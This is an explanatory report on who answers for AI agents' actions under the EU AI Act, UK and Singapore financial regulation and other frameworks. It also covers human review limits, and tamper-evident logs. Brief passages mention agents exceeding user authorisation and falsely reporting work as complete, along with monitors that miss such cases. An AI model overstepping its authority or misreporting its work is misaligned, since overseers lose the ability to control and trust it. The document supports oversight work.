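Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, detect substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, and those logs must identify the people who verified each result. For other high-risk systems, no rule specifically requires the log to show who set a limit or approved an action.

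Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar rule for deployers. This improves on the OECD principles, which set no period, but the logs may already be deleted when a finance director discovers a problem at the annual audit. The rules also cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. When an agent runs on its provider's servers, the deployer may control none of the logs and have to request them.

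The Act divides human oversight in a similar way. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They should also stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

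For accountability, the most useful part of this is the requirement that the overseer have authority. A clerk who can watch the agent's orders but needs her manager's permission to stop it does not have enough authority. A job title does not prove that someone has it either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that the chart is enough. Even a well-chosen overseer is not necessarily the accountable owner.

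Article 26 also specifies who must act when a system goes wrong, which the OECD left open. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the original dates as August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. A 2026 amendment postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. Some systems on the market before the rules start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Agent providers update their products often, so they may end up in disputes about which updates are significant.

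### Is a purchasing agent high-risk?

The AI Act covers agents because its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". It has no separate category for them. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, does not mention buying goods or making payments. Its financial entries cover systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An agent built only to buy office supplies or pay invoices is therefore not high-risk.

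The amount of money an agent can transfer does not affect whether it is high-risk, because the high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not company budgets. An agent that can transfer $5 million is no more high-risk than one with a $500 limit.

The answer is less clear for a general office agent that buys toner but could also sort job applications. Under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent ranking applicants. On a literal reading, two companies could use similar agents to buy the same toner, and only one would have to assign an overseer and keep logs, because of how its provider described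 the product.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission's reading makes sense because otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by describing its product vaguely. But it could also extend the rules to many harmless purchases. Providers can avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, and many probably will.

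The toner company could also make its purchasing agent high-risk by using it to choose freelance designers. Annex III covers recruitment and access to self-employment, so the agent would then have a high-risk purpose that its provider never intended. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties. The toner company would therefore be responsible for the design of the logs and the stop function, even though it did not write the software.

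The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not alter a system's purpose, so adding a human approver would not remove its high-risk status. Enzai, which sells software for managing AI compliance, reads the guidelines as treating a group of agents that work towards one high-risk decision as a single system, so splitting the work among several agents would not avoid that status either. Some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt from high-risk status, unless they profile people.

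The AI Act assigns little accountability for an ordinary purchasing agent. If the agent deals directly with people, such as a supplier's sales staff, its provider must generally design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. Contract, payment and data protection law still apply. But the Act does not require the log or the overseer, which the finance director would need most.

### Documented roles and frontier models

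Two general AI standards cover any use, including purchasing, and both emphasise documented roles more than the AI Act does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it document who is responsible for managing AI risks and make this clear to their staff. Executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks. The organisations also keep an inventory of their AI systems and assign responsibility for switching off any that behave inconsistently with their intended use.

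ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how to manage AI across an organisation. Senior management must assign the relevant responsibilities and tell people about them. The standard's controls include dividing responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers, and logging events at least while a system is in use. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. An independent body can certify that a company meets the standard, which is not possible with the NIST framework, so business customers can require certification in a contract.

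Neither text was written specifically for agents, and both let a company decide which roles it needs. The toner company could comply by making a committee responsible for all its AI, without assigning anyone to the purchasing agent. Certification would show that the company had a working management process, but not that anyone had checked what the agent does when a website is slow.

The EU goes into more detail about roles at the developers of the most powerful models, who can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must allocate four responsibilities for severe, large-scale risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. Signatories must also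 give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This last requirement would be equally useful for deployers.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, impose duties on large developers of frontier models but not on ordinary deployers.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is named | What they must or should record | Does it bind? | Does it address agents expressly? |
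|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework, version 1.5 | Decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users; a supervising agent, user or department for each agent | Agent identities, delegations of authority and agents' actions, with priority for high-risk ones; no retention period | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Provider, deployer and the people the deployer assigns to oversight | Automatic event logs, generally kept for at least six months | Yes, from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | No, but its definition of an AI system covers them |
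| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Executives, and other roles that the organisation chooses | Roles and responsibilities, and an inventory of AI systems | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Senior management, and the roles it assigns | Roles and responsibilities, and event logs at least while a system is in use | Only if a contract or law requires it | No |
| California and New York frontier laws | Large developers of frontier models | Safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Yes, in New York from January 1, 2027 | No |

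### Duties that no instrument assigns

None of these instruments requires a company to name one person accountable for each agent. Financial regulators in some countries hold named executives personally responsible for parts of a business, but those rules don't cover the toner company, which is not a bank. If it followed Singapore's advice by listing the agent under "purchasing department", it would still have to decide who explains the ten orders to the finance director.

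The Singapore and EU texts also don't require the deployer of an ordinary purchasing agent to record who set a spending limit, or to keep that record for a set period. Singapore recommends the record but sets no retention period, and the EU sets one only for high-risk systems. The toner company could delete its agent's history every week without breaching either text, although tax or accounting law might require it to keep the invoices.

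The duty to fix a shared fault is also missing. The platform provider, the agent provider and the toner company could each have prevented the duplicate orders, and IMDA leaves them to settle the matter by contract. The merchant could also have prevented them by asking whether the company wanted ten identical deliveries. None of these instruments requires it to ask, even though it may have been the first to see the pattern.

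People who use agents at home fall largely outside these roles. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, as the German engineering association VDE notes in its guide to the Act. Singapore's framework is for organisations. If a parent's shopping agent orders ten pushchairs, there is no deployer between the parent and the provider, and the parent is unlikely to have tested the agent or kept useful logs.

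These frameworks and laws do not set out how to divide the financial loss when an agent makes a mistake. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said at the framework's launch that it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. She added that consumer protection law still applies however a company provides its service. That may help a consumer, such as the parent with the pushchairs, but it is unlikely to help a company that bought too much toner for itself. In October 2026, the government said that existing rules cover agents and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them, as Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

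## Who inside an organisation should answer for an agent, and can they control it?

The toner company can make its head of purchasing the agent's accountable owner by typing her name into a spreadsheet, but whether she can control the agent depends on what else the company gives her. Since 2016, British banks have had to name individuals who answer for parts of their business, and their experience is the best available guide to what naming someone achieves. The chief executive of the US trading firm Knight Capital signed an annual certificate about the firm's controls, but it still lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

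### What a real assignment needs

| Condition | How the company can check it | What happens to the toner agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | The register shows one person, not a department or committee | The finance director goes from one buyer to the next looking for an explanation |
| A defined scope | The register lists the agent, its permitted tasks and its limits beside her name | The owner says she answered for stationery, not furniture |
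| Authority to stop the agent | She can suspend it without asking anyone, and has tried | She waits for the IT department while the orders continue |
| Access to records | She can open the settings and order history herself | She learns of the ten orders from the bank statement |
| Time and competence | Her workload includes hours for this job, and she can describe how the agent tends to fail | She opens the log once a quarter and does not recognise a retry loop |
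| A successor | A deputy covers her absences, and a new owner accepts the job before she leaves | The agent keeps buying on the authority of a former employee |

The most revealing check is to ask the owner to stop the agent on an ordinary working day and time how long she takes. Pausing the software may not be enough, because merchants will still deliver the orders they have accepted. She should therefore also have the authority to cancel pending orders and withdraw the agent's access to the company's account. She needs to know that nobody will punish her for a cautious stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise she will probably wait until she is certain, and the goods will already have shipped.

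When a manager leaves, companies easily forget to make someone else responsible for the agent she oversaw. Her staff soon ask who is replacing her, but the agent keeps running without a replacement. The company can guard against this by having the agent's permissions expire unless a current employee renews them.

A junior buyer may know the agent well but have no say over its budget or testing, while a chief executive has that power but will never read an order history. A company can therefore name both an owner for the agent and an executive who answers for the decision to use agents at all. If the executive skips tests to launch the agent early and save money, the owner should not have to answer for that.

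### Who answers, operates, approves and audits

Companies often call whoever works most closely with the agent its owner, which mixes up several jobs. In the toner company, a clerk might operate the agent by watching its orders and restarting it when it stalls. A department manager might approve any order over $500. The internal auditor checks afterwards whether the limits worked and whether the manager read what she approved. The head of purchasing answers for the whole arrangement, including the choice of the $500 threshold.

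The manager still answers for her own approvals. If she approves a $3,000 conference table that nobody needs, she has to explain why, but she doesn't have to explain why ten $480 orders never reached her. The person assigned to oversight under Article 26 of the EU AI Act may have only the clerk's job.

A small company can reasonably let one person both own and operate an agent. Auditing is harder to combine with the other jobs, because the auditor has to judge the owner's choices and should not report to her. The company's outside accountant could audit the agent once a year.

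### The UK's senior managers regime

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016. The Bank of England's *PS12/26* (2026) says the regime was a response to serious problems that emerged during the financial crisis. It is meant to identify senior decision-makers and make their responsibilities clear to them. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says Parliament wrote detailed requirements into law because confidence in financial regulation was low. The regime began with banks and now covers most regulated financial firms.

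Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Anyone taking a senior management role, such as chief executive or head of risk, needs their approval. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what she answers for. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the FCA's position is that activities involving AI, including risk controls and operations, must have designated senior managers.

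The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could do serious harm, and firms must confirm each year that these people are fit for their jobs. The FCA included people who approve the deployment of trading algorithms, so the idea of naming a person who approves software for use in a market predates AI agents.

A senior manager is liable when something goes wrong in her area only if the regulator can show that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, treats this "reasonable steps" test as the main difficulty in applying the regime to AI.

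Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide customers' requests for refunds of small fees, and the agent wrongly refuses thousands of them. The responsible senior manager would have a good defence, even though customers lost money, if she could show that she had the agent tested on real past requests, received weekly figures on refusals, and suspended the agent two days after the figures jumped. If she had never asked for any figures, the agent's complexity would be a weak defence.

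The regime does not require her to decide refunds herself either. PA Consulting points out that it has always allowed senior managers to delegate, outsource and rely on specialists, provided that they oversee the work and can show that they understand its risks. Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA also considers whether a manager had good grounds to think her delegate was competent. That is difficult to apply to an agent, which may handle 10,000 ordinary requests well and still fail on an unusual one.

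The regime deals with absence and succession in more detail than any of the general AI frameworks. Banks and the largest non-bank firms must take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information she needs. When a role falls vacant unexpectedly, a temporary replacement can fill it. According to the FCA, the firm has had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a candidate since April 24, 2026, whereas previously it had to obtain the approval within that time. The candidate can act in the role until the regulator decides, and the conduct rules for senior managers apply to her while she does.

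The regulators also discourage firms from sharing responsibilities. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, reports that new FCA guidance covers the limited circumstances in which two senior managers may split a responsibility that the rules require a firm to allocate. If a company lists three joint owners for an agent, each is likely to assume that another is watching it.

One enforcement case is close to that of a manager who depends on a supplier's software. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customer records to a new IT platform, which failed, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised the supplier properly, and in particular that the bank had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The two regulators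 had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

The regime worked in the sense that someone with power over the project answered personally for a specific failure. But the fine came five years after the failure, and the threat of a fine had not been enough to make TSB check its supplier. Any deterrent effect is hard to measure because it would consist of failures that never happened.

### What UK regulators have said about AI

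According to the law firm BCLP, a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024 found that 75 percent of the British financial firms surveyed were already using AI, before agents became common. It also found that 84 percent had someone accountable for their approach to AI. Only 34 percent said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46 percent reported a partial understanding, largely because they used models from other companies. Many firms had met the first condition in the table above but lacked the competence that makes it useful.

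The regulators have not created a separate senior management role for AI. In its 2024 update on AI, the FCA pointed to the existing chief operations function, which covers a firm's technology, and the existing chief risk function. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said in December 2025 that the regulator would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents.

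Firms wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps in practice. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The news site Health & Protection quotes Sheldon Mills, who led an FCA review of AI in consumer finance, as saying that the regulatory framework assumed "decisions made by people, approved by people". Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, reports his conclusion that the senior managers regime is robust where AI supports a person's decision. Greater autonomy may make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful human control.

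Mills suggested clearer guidance on reasonable steps, backed by monitoring and tools for testing AI. The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that a check before launch is no longer enough, and that firms should monitor continuously for declining performance and unusual results. For the refund agent, last year's test report would therefore be a weak defence. Another law firm, CMS, notes that respondents to the review did not want new AI-specific rules, although the meaning of reasonable steps remained unclear.

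The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* on October 19, 2026. Governance and accountability is one of the publication's three main subjects, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A month later, David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

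In late November the FCA addressed agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether the firm builds it or buys it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, which risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

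This settles who has to answer, at least for regulated firms. A senior manager at the bank cannot pass responsibility for the refund failures to the model developer. The standard she must meet to defend herself is less clear. A vague standard might make managers careful, but it might also encourage them to collect paperwork, since documents are easier to produce in an investigation than evidence of real control.

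### Singapore's financial regulator

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further than Singapore's cross-sector framework by setting out what it expects of boards and senior management. Its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, issued on October 7, 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS expects each institution to act in proportion to its risks.

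According to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026), boards and senior management should oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities", decide how much risk the institution will accept, and set policies and procedures to match. Waystone, a consultancy, summarises the draft guidelines in *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Under the draft, institutions would need to identify the AI they use (including suppliers' tools), define roles across their business, technology and risk teams, and set up ways to escalate problems. Even an institution that used little AI would need an owner, rules on permitted uses and some internal checks.

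MAS takes the same position as the FCA on suppliers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions answer for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that another company develops or operates.

These expectations do not apply yet. According to Digital Policy Alert, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on October 7, 2027, and those on AI lifecycle controls and on capability start on October 7, 2028. A board could therefore have an approved policy on agents for a year before MAS expects the controls needed to make it effective. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

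The guidelines are less binding than the UK regime. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, although it can affect how the regulator judges an institution. Under separate MAS guidelines, in force since 2021, institutions should identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions, so a bank that follows both should be able to say which executive answers for an agent. Neither text gives MAS a direct equivalent of the PRA's fine on Abarca.

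Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, proposes that a bank should give an agent no looser limits than it gives an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). An agent may need tighter limits, because it can make the same mistake thousands of times before anybody notices.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which was one of the largest traders of US shares, used software that made the same mistake millions of times. The software, called SMARS, split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It followed fixed rules, so it was not an AI agent, but it acted without anyone approving each order. The account below is based on an order that the US share-trading regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued against the firm in October 2013.

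In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

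When trading opened on August 1, orders that reached the eighth server switched Power Peg back on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the old code now kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. The toner agent similarly kept buying because it did not register that an order had gone through.

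While handling 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. These led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion in short positions. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. A group of investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

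Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the market opened, the technology team tried to diagnose the problem while the software was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too and made things worse. Knight had no procedures for such an incident.

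The lack of automatic controls did even more damage. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had come in. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software linked that limit to the flow of orders. Staff were supposed to monitor the firm's positions on a screen that had no automatic alarm. Knight had a warning the previous October, when it mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders.

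Knight did have a named officer. The SEC's market access rule requires a firm's chief executive to certify each year that its risk controls and supervisory procedures comply with the rule. The Knight chief executive's 2012 certification did not state that they complied, which the SEC treated as a separate violation. The SEC fined the firm $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant, but did not charge the chief executive or anyone else personally.

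The duty to certify let the SEC prove a clear failing without examining any code. It might have achieved more if the chief executive had taken it literally, but he signed a more weakly worded certificate that didn't require him to find out whether the limits worked. To sign an accurate certificate in the required form, he would have needed someone to test whether the limits actually blocked orders, and a test might have revealed that the $2 million limit blocked nothing.

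The chief executive's signature could not have stopped the orders on the day. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so even a chief executive with full authority would have lost a large sum while someone explained the problem to him. Knight needed a control that worked without him and someone responsible for making sure it existed. The senior managers regime is meant to provide that responsible person, although the TSB case suggests that naming someone does not guarantee that they will do the job.

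### The moral crumple zone

The SEC emphasised that Knight had no procedure for checking the work of the technician who missed a server. Organisations sometimes blame the individual instead. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, a person who had little control may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

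One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish stresses that automation had shaped those mistakes by leaving pilots with little practice in flying by hand and then returning control to them when the speed sensors failed.

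In a more recent case, a car that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018 was driving itself when it struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

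The Uber driver deserved some of the blame, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Elish's idea is most useful here as a warning about how blame concentrates. Uber had given her the monotonous job of watching a machine that usually worked, a job people are known to do badly. An employer who gives someone the same job with an AI agent helps to cause the resulting lapse in attention.

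The head of purchasing would be in a crumple zone if she were named the agent's owner but had no access to its settings. Because executives usually control budgets, testing and staff, naming someone more senior reduces the risk but does not remove it. A senior manager who answers for a purchased agent that she cannot inspect may also take the blame for the supplier's choices, and her firm may find it convenient to let her.

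*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using a system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. She must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Because this condition concerns people's understanding, a complete log can provide traceability without satisfying it. Under the separate "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts.

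In the toner case, a company could fail the tracing condition without noticing. The head of purchasing knows that she answers for the orders but has never heard of a retry routine. An engineer at the agent provider understands the routine but does not expect to answer for a customer's orders. The condition fails because neither person both understands the routine and expects to answer for the orders. The provider could fix this by explaining the routine to its customers, or the company could insist on a demonstration before it switches the agent on.

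The words "in a position to understand" are ambiguous. A strict reading requires that the head of purchasing had the time and training to use the information. This fits better with the condition's purpose and with the conditions for a valid assignment than a loose reading, under which she need only have been able to understand the routine in theory, even if the provider described it on page 90 of a manual. A supplier could then make her responsible just by sending her a long document.

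### How well do people check an agent's work?

A person with authority, records and training can still approve mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent.

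Experience clearly helped, but the experts still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Training in AI may not solve the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial was small, and a doctor diagnosing a patient has more reason to concentrate than a clerk approving one order after another.

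Rare errors are especially hard to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. If this carries over to agents, people will become worse at checking an agent as it improves, because there will be fewer mistakes to keep them alert.

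Some evidence of how people supervise agents in ordinary work comes from software development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed how people use its coding agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without approving individual steps in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic also reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission.

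An approval rate of 93 percent does not prove that developers are careless, because the agent may usually ask to do sensible things. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That may suit a programmer who can undo an edit, but it is riskier for purchases and payments, where the interruption may come after the money has gone.

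Laws that only require a person in the loop tend not to account for these limits. The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. He warned that such policies can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift responsibility onto the overseer. He proposed requiring institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show that any human oversight works, before relying on either.

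### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the bank's refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take about 83 hours, so the bank would need at least eleven people working eight-hour shifts without breaks to supervise one agent.

A single reviewer who tried to approve all 10,000 actions in an eight-hour shift would have less than three seconds for each, which is enough time to click a button but not to read a customer's complaint. A company that gives one person this job is therefore holding her responsible for actions she cannot control, however senior she is.

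Hiring eleven reviewers might not solve the problem. If ten of the day's actions were wrong and the reviewers missed 30 percent of them, the rate in Wolfe's experiment, they would still miss about three. The bank would also lose most of the savings that justified using the agent.

### Four ways to reduce the load

Most companies will ask people to approve only the riskiest actions. If the bank's software sends a reviewer 2 percent of the agent's actions, she gets 200 a day and can spend two minutes on each in under seven hours. The method depends on recognising risk in advance, so it would catch a refund of £5,000 but not thousands of wrongly refused refunds of £5. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's guidance presents a similar choice to consumers, who can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they have set.

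Sampling finds the repeated small errors that risk-based approval misses. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check a random sample of 960 of the 10,000 in one shift. If 100 actions are wrong, she can expect to see nine or ten of them and is almost certain to see at least one. If ten are wrong, her chance of seeing any is about 64 percent, and if one is wrong, it is less than 10 percent. These figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. Because she checks after the agent has acted, sampling works best where the company can correct a mistake afterwards, for instance by paying a refund late.

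Only automatic limits act fast enough to stop a failure like Knight's. Software that blocked new orders once the firm's unwanted positions passed $2 million would have stopped SMARS almost immediately. Limits work without a reviewer, but somebody has to choose them well. The toner company, for example, needed a limit on repeated orders for the same item. Limits that are too tight create so many exceptions that people soon approve them without reading.

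Software can also judge individual actions in place of a person. Anthropic built an automatic checker for its coding agent and reported that it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. The checker missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user had authorised. It may be better than a tired person who approves almost everything, but it is not good enough for actions that nobody can undo. The owner would also have to answer for choosing the checker and for knowing how often it fails.

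Finally, a company can audit the people who approve actions. Singapore's framework recommends tracking warning signs such as a low rejection rate, but a low rate may just mean that the agent makes few mistakes. A better test is to mix some deliberately bad requests in with the real ones, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The software must block these requests even if the reviewer approves them. If a refund reviewer misses half of them, the owner can give the reviewer fewer requests, provide more information about each one, or stop counting the reviewer's approval as a safeguard.

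## What records can trace an agent's action to a responsible party?

The head of purchasing may be able to stop her agent in seconds but not be able to explain what it did. After the ten toner orders, she has ten invoices and a bank statement listing ten payments. She can tell from these that the agent bought too much, but not why it ordered again or who allowed it to spend $4,800 in a morning.

### What to record for each action

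An investigator needs to know which version of which agent acted, on whose behalf, under what authority and in response to which inputs. She also needs the exact command the agent sent to other software (a "tool call"), any human approval, the result and the time. The table shows a possible log entry for the second of the ten orders, which was the first unnecessary one.

| Field | Entry for the second order | What an investigator can learn |
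|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Purchasing agent 14; agent software 3.2; model version of September 1; instructions, revision 7 | Whether the fault began with an update |
| Principal | The company; toner request from a third-floor employee, task 5521 | Whose purchase it was, and which request led to it |
| Authority used | Credential 88, granted by the head of purchasing: office supplies, $500 an order, $5,000 a day; $480 already spent today | Which limits applied, and who set them |
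| Inputs | Merchant's page after the first order: no confirmation within 30 seconds; copy saved as page 301 | What the agent was reacting to |
| Tool call | Place order: four toner cartridges at $120, total $480 | Exactly what the agent tried to do |
| Approval | None required for orders of $500 or less | Whether a person had a chance to refuse |
| Result | Order sent; no confirmation; outcome unknown | What the software knew at that moment |
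| Time | 09:14:37, company server clock | The sequence of events |

The saved page shows the cause of the mistake, and the result shows how the software could have avoided it. "Outcome unknown" is different from "failed", and software that recorded every slow confirmation as a failure would log failed orders that the merchant's own records contradict. If the merchant confirms the order at 09:31, the software should leave this entry unchanged and add a new one that refers to it, because the investigator needs to see what information the agent had at 09:14.

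The authority field shows whether the $3,000 conference table was purchased because someone mistyped the spending limit or because the software ignored a correct one. A screenshot of today's settings would not show this, since someone may have corrected the limit after the table arrived.

The software that passes the agent's commands to other systems should write these entries, rather than the agent itself, because agents sometimes report work as complete when it isn't. The software should write one entry before it sends a command and another when it gets a response, so that a crash in between still leaves evidence of the attempt. It should also record commands that it blocks, because repeated attempts, such as forty tries at the same purchase, indicate a problem with the agent even if they all fail.

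### Making changes to a log visible

The parties that might have caused a loss often control the records of it. The head of purchasing might want to change a mistyped limit in the log, and the agent provider might want to remove evidence that its software ignored a correctly entered limit. A hash chain can make such changes detectable.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length. The same data always produces the same value, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. For a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same value. A hash chain calculates a value for each log entry like this:

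h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_(i-1) is the value for the previous entry, || joins the two, and H is the hash function. The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h_0. Each value therefore depends on its own entry and every entry before it.

A simple calculation can illustrate the effect in place of a real hash function. Starting from 1, each step multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the order amount and keeps the last three digits. Suppose someone later changes the second order from $480 to $48.

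| Order | Original amount | Original value | Altered amount | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480 | 487 | $480 | 487 |
| 2 | $480 | 889 | $48 | 457 |
| 3 | $480 | 703 | $480 | 679 |

The third order is unchanged, but its value no longer matches, and neither would the values for the other seven. An auditor who recalculates the chain can see that the trouble starts at the second order. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, since many different amounts give the same last three digits. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values.)

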